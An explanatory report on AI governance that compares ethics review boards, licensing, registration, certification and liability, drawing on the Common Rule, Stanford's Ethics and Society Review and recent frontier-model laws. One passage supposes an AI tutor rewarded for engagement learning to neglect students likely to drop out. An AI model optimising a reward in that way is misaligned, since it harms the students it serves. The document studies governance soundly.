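# Licensing, registration and liability as alternatives to research ethics review for AI development

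## The four instruments and how they differ

Ethics review, licensing, registration and liability are four ways of controlling work that may hurt people. Universities rely mainly on ethics review, in which a committee reads a research plan and decides whether the work may start. These committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and research ethics committees in most other countries, developed to protect research participants. Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people who never took part in a study, and companies do much of the work that might harm them. Lawyers, economists and policy writers have therefore turned to the other three instruments, which governments have long used for aircraft, medicines, businesses and cars.

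### Why a developer may take too much risk

A company that builds an AI system pays for its own staff, computers and precautions. If the system later helps a criminal shut down a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Economists call a loss that falls on people outside the decision an external cost. Suppose that another month of testing costs the developer $1 million and lowers the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. The testing prevents $2 million of expected harm, so society as a whole gains from it, but a developer who will never pay for the accident loses $1 million by doing it.

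*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economic theory, gives the general form of the problem. Let x be what a party spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A party that never pays for the harm minimizes only x, so it spends nothing on care.

Lawmakers can close this gap *ex ante*, by requiring permission, inspection or disclosure before any harm occurs, or *ex post*, by making whoever causes harm pay for it. The distinction is not sharp, since a firm that expects to pay for accidents already has a reason to run the tests. But an ex post rule affects conduct only through that expectation, and it does not require any official to review the work before someone is hurt.

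### Frontier models, training compute and open weights

Recent AI laws target a small group of companies called frontier developers, which make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because "most capable" would be awkward to argue over in court, California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

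That count is the model's training compute, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Under the Californian definition, it includes the original training run and any later training the developer adds. With 10,000 chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, a developer would take about four months to reach 10²⁶ operations. The Californian law puts its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

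Training adjusts a model's weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall those copies. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still change or withdraw the model.

### Permission, notice and proof

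In the United States, a doctor who wants to try a new drug on patients first sends the plan to an ethics review board. The rules for trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB Functions and Operations*, let the board approve the plan, demand changes or refuse. To approve a plan, the board must find, among other things, that the study keeps risks to subjects low, that those risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained, that the choice of subjects is fair, and that they will give informed consent. The board reviews the study again at least once a year. Hospital managers may stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has refused.

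After research begins, the board can still suspend or end its approval if researchers depart from the board's requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. The health department's rule granting this power appears in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, and the FDA has adopted an identical provision for the trials it regulates.

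A licence is permission that the law requires for an activity and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. A pilot must satisfy the aviation authority before flying, and must stop if the licence is lost. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for American states, treats licensing as the most restrictive option on a scale that starts with leaving matters to the market. It cites Nebraska's test, under which licensing is appropriate when the potential harm to the public is serious enough, practitioners work independently and nobody can supervise them closely, their work is clearly distinct from that of other regulated professions, and the public does not generally do the work for itself.

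Governments also license products and facilities. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for schemes in which a product needs official clearance, and uses American regulation of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as its templates. The builder of a reactor needs a permit to construct it and a licence to operate it, so the authority can refuse at either stage. A licensing scheme for AI must likewise specify whether the company or each model needs permission, and whether permission is needed before training, before release or both.

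An ethics board's approval can be seen as a narrow kind of licence. It covers a single study, usually comes from a committee at the researcher's own institution, and is required only for research on human subjects.

Registration is a duty to tell an authority who is doing what, but not to wait for its approval. A company's founder files a name and an address with the company register, and the registrar does not judge whether the business is a good idea. In the National Governors Association's scheme, a person in a registered occupation must file before starting work but does not have to prove any training.

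New York's new rule for AI developers creates a register, but its wording is close to that of a licence. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), from 1 January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives basic details about the company: its names and addresses, its main owners and three contact persons. The section gives the office no grounds to reject a complete filing. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office publishes a list of companies that have filed, and each must renew its statement at least every two years. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened.

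Certification, a fifth device, usually works as an attachment to one of the other four. It is an official finding that a system meets a standard. Having it brings advantages, but lacking it is not illegal. An example is a voluntary safety mark on electric kettles, when shops may also sell unmarked ones. The advantage may be customers' trust or a legal benefit. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016), an early legal study, stressed how easily AI developers can hide and scatter their work. It proposed limited liability for the makers and operators of certified AI systems and strict liability for those of uncertified ones, so certification would be optional but going without it could become expensive.

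### Negligence and strict liability

Liability applies after harm has occurred. After a road accident, the injured person claims against the driver, and if they cannot settle, a court decides whether the driver must pay. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if they failed to take reasonable care (also called due care). Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm they caused, however careful they were. Shavell writes that negligence is the usual rule and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

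Suppose a delivery firm's van has a brake failure and injures a cyclist, causing the cyclist a $100,000 loss. The firm had serviced the van on schedule, and no ordinary service would have found the flaw. Under negligence the firm pays nothing and the cyclist bears the loss, while under strict liability the firm pays the $100,000. If the firm had skipped a service that would have caught the fault, it would pay under either rule.

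The two rules can still produce the same amount of care. Say that servicing costs $300 per van each year and cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $1,000 to $500, which is more than the service costs, so the service is worthwhile. A strictly liable firm would expect to pay $1,000 in damages without the service, or $800 with it ($300 for the service plus $500 in damages), so it services the van. Under negligence, if courts treat the service as due care, a firm that services the van owes no damages. It therefore compares $1,000 to $300 and makes the same choice. Shavell shows that this holds in general, provided that courts set the standard of care correctly and damages equal the harm. The model also assumes that injurers pay all they owe, an assumption that later refinements of the theory relax.

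Strict liability and negligence differ in how much of the activity takes place under them. Suppose one more van would earn the firm $600 a year before servicing and accident costs. Servicing costs $300 and the remaining accidents cost $500, so society would be better off without the van. Under strict liability the firm would pay the full $800, so it does not buy the van. Under negligence it pays only the $300 for servicing, so it buys the van and leaves cyclists to bear the remaining risk. For an AI company, the number of vans might correspond to the number of models it trains or how widely it deploys them.

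Courts also need less information to apply strict liability than negligence. Under strict liability, a judge has to establish the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, the judge must also work out what proper care would have been and what the defendant actually did. Courts cannot observe some precautions. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A negligence standard cannot cover such precautions, but strict liability still gives drivers a reason to take them. However, victims who expect full compensation under strict liability have less reason to protect themselves. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim loses the claim.

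### The instruments side by side

| | Ethics review | Licence | Registration | Certification | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the duty** | A plan for research on human subjects | A plan to do something that is illegal without permission | Carrying on a listed activity | Nothing; the developer chooses to apply | Harm to someone else |
| **Who decides** | A board, usually at the research institution | A public authority | Nobody; an office records the filing | An authority, or a private body acting for it | A court, once the victim sues |
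| **What the developer must do** | Get approval, then report changes and problems | Show competence or safety, then keep to the conditions | File the required facts and keep them current | Show that the system meets the standard | Pay damages: after careless conduct (negligence) or regardless of care (strict liability) |
| **What happens on breach** | The board suspends or ends its approval | Penalties for acting without a licence; loss of the licence | Usually a fine | Loss of the certificate and its advantages | A judgment that the victim can enforce |
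| **What the authority learns** | The research plan and the risks to subjects, in advance | Evidence of competence or safety, in advance | Who is active and how to reach them | Test results, from those who apply | The facts of one accident, afterwards |

A scheme's name does not reliably show which kind of instrument it is. The National Governors Association points out that a "certified nurse aide" in the United States often works in what is really a licensed occupation, because nobody may do the job in a federally regulated nursing home without the certificate.

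A larger dispute of the same kind broke out over AI in 2026. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing. Three weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing regime, because the administration had revoked public access to one of Anthropic's models and OpenAI appeared to be limiting one of its own to a few American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*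 likewise calls the later framework voluntary "in name only". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

As written, the order does not create a licence, because it sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part. If officials can still stop a release, they have the power of refusal that defines a licence, but without published criteria for using it.

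### Combining the instruments, and two meanings of "alternative"

Several of these instruments can apply at once, as they do to motorists, who hold a licence, register their car and pay for the accidents they negligently cause. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better for society than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risks, while injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) adds administrative costs to the factors that determine how much to rely on each.

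An "alternative to ethics review" can likewise mean either a replacement for the review boards or a way to cover risks they never handled. With a replacement, a laboratory that now takes its studies to a board would instead answer to a licensing authority or the courts. As for the risks that boards don't handle, under the FDA's rule they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", and a company that trains a model without studying any human subjects has no study plan to submit to them. In such a case, a licence for frontier models would not take any work away from the boards, and volunteers in a drug trial would still need them.

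## What research ethics review covers and what it leaves out

The main American rules on ethics review are in the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. The government first published it in 1991 and based it on the principles of the Belmont Report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). A national commission wrote that report in 1979 in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. Its three principles are respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice. The abuses had harmed research subjects, who are the people the Common Rule protects.

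### The Common Rule, step by step

A project needs a review board's full approval only if it has a qualifying link to the federal government, counts as research, involves a human subject and is not exempt. The board then decides whether it meets the criteria for approval. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the definitions for each step.

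The Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, if that agency has adopted the rule. Private companies count as institutions under the rule, so a company that takes a federal grant to study human subjects has the same duties as a university. The rule does not cover a company that studies people at its own expense in a field that no participating agency regulates. But the FDA's own rules require review of drug makers' trials, whoever pays for them.

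Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and it can include development, testing and evaluation. For example, an online shoe shop might show customers a button in two colours to see which sells more shoes. The test is arguably not research if the owner only wants to choose a button, but it probably is if the owner wants to publish a finding about how colour affects buyers. The rule explicitly excludes several activities, including journalism, public health surveillance and criminal investigations.

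A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information by interacting or intervening with the person, or by using identifiable private information without ever meeting them. Intervening includes changing the person's surroundings for the research. Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. Agencies must re-examine this definition at least every four years with experts on re-identification, since a technique that links anonymous records to names could bring more research under the rule.

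Some research on human subjects is exempt from full approval by a review board. Anonymous surveys usually qualify. Researchers can also conduct brief, harmless and painless "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree beforehand, such as having them solve puzzles in a noisy room. They can re-use identifiable private information if it is publicly available or if they record it without anything that would identify the person. For a few exempt categories, a board still checks the privacy safeguards.

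Everything else goes to the board, which has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. Its criteria closely match the FDA's and emphasize reasonable risks to subjects and informed consent. Where appropriate, the researchers must also protect privacy and monitor the data for signs of harm to subjects.

Like the FDA's rule, the Common Rule limits which risks a review board may weigh. Under section 46.111(a)(2), the board should disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge", such as effects on public policy. The same paragraph requires the board to weigh the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce, so it can count that knowledge as a benefit but should not count the harm people may later do with it as a risk.

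One reason for this limit is the fear that review boards would overreach. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the web page of a programme that examines these wider effects, describes this fear as not unreasonable, because almost every action carries some risk of harm. A board that could weigh a study's influence on public policy could also block research on policing or drug use because its members feared the conclusions.

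The clause was still in force in July 2026, when it appeared in *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, the Justice Department's copy of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. HHS is considering revising the Common Rule, but its stated aims are to reduce burdens and ambiguity, partly by widening exemptions. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reported in September that HHS was still working on the proposal and had not published it.

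### Two AI projects under the rule

A university laboratory with a federal grant can most likely train a language model on a large collection of public web pages without any ethics review. The work is federally supported research, and the collection contains the words of millions of living people. But the researchers do not interact with those people, most of what people post on open web pages is not private, and the study is hardly about them. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) explains that boards such as Stanford's treat a project whose topic is an algorithm, and not human behaviour, as outside human-subjects research.

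A program that collects web pages can also pick up more sensitive text, such as leaked medical records that the patients could reasonably have expected to stay private. Even if the university decided that the project involved human subjects, the researchers could still invoke the exemption for publicly available information. If the project went to a full review anyway, the board would look at risks to the people in the records, such as the model repeating a patient's diagnosis. On the usual reading of the rule, the board should not consider the possibility that strangers will use the finished model for fraud, because that would be a long-range effect.

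Suppose another team, also with a federal grant, recruits 1,000 adults for a study of companion chatbots. For a month, half talk to a version that gives affectionate replies and half to a neutral one, and all fill in a weekly questionnaire about loneliness. These people are human subjects, because the team changes their surroundings and collects information from them. The exemption for benign interventions probably does not apply, because a month is not brief and an affectionate chatbot might do lasting harm to someone who is lonely. If the team misled participants about the study's purpose, the exemption would also require that they had agreed in advance to be misled.

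The chatbot study therefore needs a board's approval. The board could ask what the team will do when a participant mentions suicide, who can read the conversations and how participants can leave the study. It could refuse approval if the answers were poor. It should not ask whether chatbot companies will use the results to make their products harder to stop using.

The Common Rule would not apply if the chatbot's maker ran the same experiment on its own customers with its own money. The company would not need anyone's approval unless some other law required it. A month-long study of 1,000 volunteers can therefore receive closer scrutiny than a product with millions of users.

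### Limits in the law

The argument that review boards do little to constrain AI risk rests partly on the law and partly on how boards work in practice. Legal and practical problems need different solutions. Better training for board members, for example, does not affect projects they never review.

Boards may have somewhat more room to consider outsiders than the clause on long-range effects suggests. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), HHS's advisory committee on human research (SACHRP) found that the regulations largely fail to address people who are not subjects but whom a study may put at risk, such as a vaccine trial participant's family, who might catch the virus. The committee noted that many boards already consider such people, and that the United States government had provided reparations to the infected partners and children of the men in the Tuskegee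 study. It recommended that boards identify and reduce these risks when they are more than minimal, taking into account how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is and how directly the research would cause it.

This reading would help with some AI studies. If volunteers try out an AI agent that sends e-mails to strangers, a board could ask what might happen to the strangers. It would help much less with a model that somebody else may misuse two years later, because the harm is hard to foresee and depends on other people's decisions. SACHRP also acknowledged that research on anonymous data can harm whole groups without any board reviewing it, and assigned responsibility for that problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors.

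The rule also does not cover most research that private companies fund themselves. Some companies have set up ethics committees anyway. Microsoft's research division established a review programme in 2013 that looks at effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. Bernstein and colleagues admire this approach and describe it as rare. Management decides what powers a company committee has, whereas under the federal rules managers cannot overrule a board's refusal to approve research.

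Companies have another reason to submit to review if their scientists want to publish. Many academic journals and conferences reject studies that needed an ethics committee's approval and did not get it. This does not affect companies that keep their results to themselves.

### Limits in practice

Even where boards have jurisdiction, they may be poorly equipped to judge AI. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, investigated how academic and corporate committees review AI and data science. The institute surveyed the literature, held workshops in May 2021 with 42 members of public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. It also worked with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute to write six mock research proposals for committee members to practise on.

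The study identified six challenges. Many committees lack the resources, expertise and training to judge AI projects, and their members are often unpaid volunteers. The traditional principles come from medicine, where a researcher deals with a patient, and fit poorly when the researcher deals only with a dataset. Newer principles for AI exist, but committees do not apply them consistently. When several institutions work together, or a university works with a company, more than one committee may review the same project, applying different standards and causing delays. Committees give only one opinion, at the start of the research, but many harms become visible later. Finally, corporate committees often keep their procedures and decisions secret and bind outside experts with non-disclosure agreements.

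The Ada Lovelace Institute gives examples of ethics committees approving image-recognition studies that claimed to identify gay people or criminals from their faces. Workshops and interviews can show that such problems occur and how insiders explain them, but not how many committees have them. The workshops also took place more than five years ago. Committees may have gained experience with AI since then, but the systems they would have to assess have become far more capable.

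To ease the shortage of expertise, the institute recommends paying reviewers and bringing in people from other disciplines and people the research will affect. Timing is a harder problem. The report notes that less than a year passed between early research on generating images from text and the first commercial products, so it proposes reviewing high-risk projects in stages, for example when researchers collect the data and again before they publish.

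In the United States, the 2018 version of the Common Rule reduced follow-up. A board normally no longer has to keep reviewing a study that has reached data analysis, or one that qualified for the quicker procedure for low-risk research. If an AI project collects recordings from volunteers and then trains a model on them, the training might well count as data analysis, in which case the board's regular reviews could end when training starts.

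Boards also review one project at a time, usually at one institution. Suppose that one university finds a cheaper way to train models, a second publishes a useful dataset, and a company combines the two in a system that can break into computer networks. No board would have reviewed the whole system, and each would have been right to consider its own study harmless to participants.

In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) also argue for reviewing research after it has begun. They complain that for some researchers ethics review has become a box-ticking exercise to get through. They would keep the review at the start and add another afterwards.

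Conferences where much AI research appears have a different kind of ethics review, in which reviewers can flag papers that raise ethical concerns, and the figures for it are more recent. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference made several acceptances conditional on changes and rejected one paper on ethical grounds. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied the International Conference on Learning Representations, which publishes all its submissions and reviews. They collected 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They looked for later versions of those papers and found 446.

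In 217 of the 446, the authors made no visible change in response to the concern. In another 153, they mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of possible harms. In the remaining 76 (17%), they changed the methods or procedures in question. Some removed information that identified people, and others added safety tests or obtained consent.

To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and interviewed three authors. They found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. By then the original reviewers had no influence, and the next conference's reviewers might not notice the problem. One interviewee described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

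The 17% leaves out accepted papers and authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and flags may have had more effect in both groups. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so some authors may have had good reason to ignore it. But some of the 76 may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the flag. The figures still fit the simple explanation that reviewers who arrive after the experiments are finished can change little except the text. The researchers recommend an ethics check before the full paper, and would require authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

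### Proposals for stronger boards

Supporters of review boards can reply that the original boards worked. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, written in the early 2010s, argued that university boards had "proven able to regulate experimental practices" despite criticism and limited formal powers. They also pointed to the guidelines on recombinant DNA that biologists drew up at the Asilomar conference in 1975, which set containment standards and prohibited some experiments, such as cloning pathogens. Scientists have largely followed those guidelines, even though breaking them might have brought a competitive advantage.

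Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards for AI research, modelled on research ethics review. Experts would classify each proposal as either narrow AI, such as a spelling checker, or work that might lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at roughly human level or above. Measures for the second kind would range from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. The boards would encourage safety research unless it was itself too dangerous.

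The precedents support part of this proposal, since they suggest that scientists will accept prior review and even give up some experiments. But human-subjects boards have power over researchers because the researchers' institutions want federal money, and they review risks that a study plan can describe fairly well. Yampolskiy and Fox do not explain what would give an AI board similar power over a private company. A board that could forbid privately funded research would be close to a licensing authority.

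In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a legal scholar and then a federal judge, proposed that a federal board review all research projects in certain dangerous fields and forbid those that posed an undue risk to human survival. A project in these fields would need approval whether or not it used public money or human subjects.

Because a national board cannot stop work abroad, Grant Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013) proposed a treaty. A body of experts would judge whether an emerging technology, including advanced AI, gave sufficient cause for concern. If it did, member states would have to regulate the research or temporarily ban it. Posner's and Wilson's plans, neither of which has become law, both keep the central idea of ethics review, that experts should judge the work before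 it does harm, but drop the local committee and its focus on research subjects.

A 2026 proposal by Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas stays closer to the existing boards. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026), they argue that boards are well suited to technologies whose risks nobody can list in advance. They cite CRISPR, a gene-editing method that boards were able to handle although nobody had foreseen it when the review system began. They would extend the protection that research subjects now have to everyone an AI system affects, from direct users to whole populations. Their boards would sort AI systems into risk categories case by case and build up precedents, instead of applying the fixed lists in the European Union's AI Act.

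Precedent is useful in a fast-moving field because a board can decide a new case without waiting for the legislature to amend a list. But the first developers to bring a new kind of system would not know how the board would treat it. The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because boards have reviewed trials of gene editing in patients, who are research subjects in the ordinary sense. The populations that an AI system may affect are much harder to define.

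### Stanford's test of review tied to grants

In 2020, Stanford University began a milder reform, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). A panel considers the risks that ethics boards leave out, and researchers do not receive their grant until they have completed the review. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist and one of the ESR's founders, explained in an interview that the review is tied to funding because many AI projects need funding but never have to go to an ethics board (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*).

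Researchers submit a statement of at least a page with their grant application. They describe the main risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then name principles for reducing those risks and explain how their research design follows those principles. The ESR added this second part because early applicants tended to mention a risk and argue that it was unlikely.

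The funding programme first judges proposals on their merits and picks those it would like to fund. At least two members of the ESR's panel then read each one, one who knows the field and one with a different background. The panel has included philosophers, historians and sociologists as well as computer scientists and medical researchers. Panel members write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, but the researchers do not see the ratings. The panel clears low-risk projects at this stage. For the others, the researchers reply to the comments, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or recommends against funding. The funding programme makes the final decision.

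Bernstein and colleagues reported on the first year, when the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked the researchers for a reply on all the large grants and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. One large project was to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would learn to neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them on diverse groups of students and consult experts on educational equity.

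Another team was working on non-invasive sensing of stress at work, which an oppressive employer might use to watch staff. The team's first answers were about protecting the study's own data. After further discussion, it committed to explaining in every paper from the project what privacy features its design had and why they mattered. These explanations might influence other engineers, but they do not restrict a company that later sells the technology.

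Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects to evaluate the process. Researchers from 23 projects answered, and the paper's charts show 26 respondents. Fifteen (58%) agreed at least somewhat that the review had influenced their project's design. All 26 were willing to go through it again, though eight only if they had to. With so few answers, the uncertainty is large. Stanford University gives a 95% interval of 37% to 77% for the first result and 87% to 100% for the second.

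Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific part of their project that they had changed because of the review. One team had considered reorganising its whole research question around privacy. Six were at too early a stage to point to a specific change but expected the review to influence their project, and five saw no effect. One more thought the review could have changed the project if the data had not already been collected. For 26 of the 35 projects, the panel raised at least one risk that the researchers had not written down.

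Self-reports like these are good evidence that researchers tolerated the process and that many found it useful. They are weaker evidence that it changed their research, and no evidence that it prevented harm. The study had no comparison group and did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand. Some had applied to the programme because of the ethics review, so the sample may have been more sympathetic than most scientists. The people who designed the ESR also ran the study, though they brought in outsiders for the interviews and kept one author, a dean with authority over some participants, away from the data. Respondents who hoped for another grant from the programme may also have answered more favourably.

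The survey also asked whether the panel should have the power to reject proposals, and 20 of the 26 agreed at least somewhat. Several engineers were more hesitant in the interviews. One worried that funding decisions would turn into a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. Another thought that ethical concerns about a result could make the research more important to do. A medical researcher doubted that the panel should have much authority if it faced no consequences when a project it had approved went wrong.

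By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth over $67 million in funding, according to its joint response with Stanford's AI institute to the National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias was the most common risk, arising in 80% of the institute's projects. Deliberate misuse came up in 61%, and the danger of making existing inequalities worse in 60%. UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) explains that the NSF had asked for advice because the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act directs it to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it judges grant proposals.

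According to Stanford HAI's response, researchers without ethical training need a template with specific questions, such as what happens if the tool fails once people rely on it. Reviewers do better when they consider a technology in the setting where people will use it, because the same tool raises different problems in a hospital and a school. Review also takes time and expertise, and Stanford HAI suggests that the NSF might find it quicker to add one or two specialists to its existing panels than to set up a separate process.

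In one case, a team planned an algorithm to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The ESR panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had offered. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the ESR, which began to develop a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Most ethics boards could not have done this much under the Common Rule. The response reports how many projects the panel reviewed and which risks it found, but not whether the safeguards were still in place after the money had been spent.

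The method can work on a larger scale. Every proposal in line for funding from Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, went through an ethics check, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Applicants filled in a checklist, and outside experts examined proposals that raised ethical issues, with a deeper assessment for the serious or complex ones.

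### Companies that pay for their own research

A condition on a grant binds only those who want the grant. Bernstein and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that the ESR threatens academic freedom, since researchers who dislike the review can look for money elsewhere. A company with its own revenue or investors already has money from elsewhere. The sums are also very different. All the projects the ESR had reviewed by late 2024 were worth about $67 million together, whereas California's law counts a frontier developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

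Companies could impose a similar condition on themselves. Bernstein and colleagues suggest making new positions or interns conditional on review, and they report interest from industry, where a firm can lose its customers' trust over an embarrassing project. But the managers who introduce such a condition can waive it, and they will be most tempted to when a competitor is about to release a better model.

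A government could also require ethics review of companies that want its contracts or the use of publicly owned computers, and some AI developers would accept. A developer that needed neither could still train and release its models without review, unless the law imposed a duty regardless of who paid for the work, as Posner's board would have done.

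## Why AI development is hard to regulate

Even a duty that applies to every developer, whoever funds the work, needs officials to find the developers, inspect what they do and, after an accident, work out who was to blame. In 2016, Scherer argued that AI would make these tasks harder than they had been with the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century. Nuclear power stations and car factories need expensive buildings and machinery, and most of their staff have to work on site. Only governments and large companies could afford them, and they were hard to hide, so regulators had little trouble identifying who was creating a risk and where.

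Scherer argues that AI development can be discreet (needing little visible infrastructure), diffuse (done by people in many places), discrete (using components designed separately) and opaque (hard for outsiders to inspect). These features mainly hamper rules that apply before any harm occurs. Scherer also describes the difficulty of defining AI, foreseeing what it will do and controlling it. The last two problems weaken liability after harm has occurred.

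### Four features of AI development

AI development is hard to detect when it needs little visible infrastructure. Scherer wrote that anyone with a reasonably modern computer, or even a smartphone, could contribute from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. Regulators cannot inspect workplaces they do not know about. Registration and licensing suffer most, because both rely on the authority noticing who fails to apply. If developers can work unseen, reckless ones can ignore the requirement with little risk of being caught, while careful ones comply.

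AI development is diffuse when the people building a single component are far apart and need not belong to the same organisation. Scherer's example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning tools that anyone can use and propose changes to. By April 2015 its contributors had made more than 18,000 changes. On 2 April alone, nine users made nineteen. Two gave their location as Switzerland, two as France, one as the United States and one as India, and others gave none. Such contributors may have no contract with one another and may not use their real names. A French licence requirement for work on the library would have covered perhaps two of that day's nine contributors, and the others could have continued without them. This is mainly a problem for licensing, because no single applicant or country has power over the project.

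Discreteness means that people can make the parts of a system in different places and years without any plan to combine them. A developer may combine code from several free libraries with commercial software and off-the-shelf hardware, and the people who wrote a library usually cannot know who will use it. Suppose a programmer writes a routine that recognises shapes in photographs to sort fruit. Years later, a company builds it into a delivery drone, which mistakes a child for a post. An inspector who had examined the fruit sorter would have found nothing wrong with it.

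After the accident, the child's family might have a dozen possible defendants. Scherer expected courts to hesitate to blame a component maker far removed from the harm. Discreteness therefore weakens liability most, although he noted that courts had long known how to divide responsibility among the makers of defective car parts.

Opacity means that outsiders cannot see how a system works. A car has about 30,000 parts, but its manufacturer, suppliers and ordinary mechanics all understand how the parts fit together. The code in an AI system, by contrast, is often a trade secret and may be hard to reconstruct from the finished product, so even a company that builds its own products on the system might not detect a flaw in it.

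Inspectors and certifiers have little basis for approving a system they cannot understand, and people injured by it have trouble proving negligence. Scherer cites *Ferguson v. Bombardier*, in which the plaintiffs blamed a plane crash on a defective autopilot. The court excluded the testimony of one of their witnesses because it was equally consistent with the defendants' theory that the operator had loaded the plane badly.

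### Definition, foreseeability and control

A law on AI has to state what it covers. The leading textbook of the time, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, listed eight definitions of AI in four groups: thinking like a human, acting like a human, thinking rationally and acting rationally. None of the eight suited a regulator. Chess was once treated as a test of intelligence, but after a computer beat the world's best player in 1997, people concluded that chess did not require it. A definition based on pursuing goals could cover a simple stamping machine. One based on rational action would cover harmless chess programs and leave out erratic systems, which may be more dangerous because nobody can predict them. Scherer settled for defining AI as machines that perform tasks that would require intelligence if a human performed them, and admitted that this definition was circular.

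According to a commentary on the article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, this is probably not a serious obstacle. Governments regulate energy, medicine and transport even though the boundaries of these fields are vague. A legislature could adopt a broad definition and let the regulator decide which systems deserve attention.

Recent laws on frontier models, such as California's, use a compute threshold instead of a definition of intelligence. The threshold excludes stamping machines and chess programs, and it mostly solves the definition problem for the largest developers. But it measures how much computing went into a model rather than what the model can do, so the problem remains for capable systems built with little compute.

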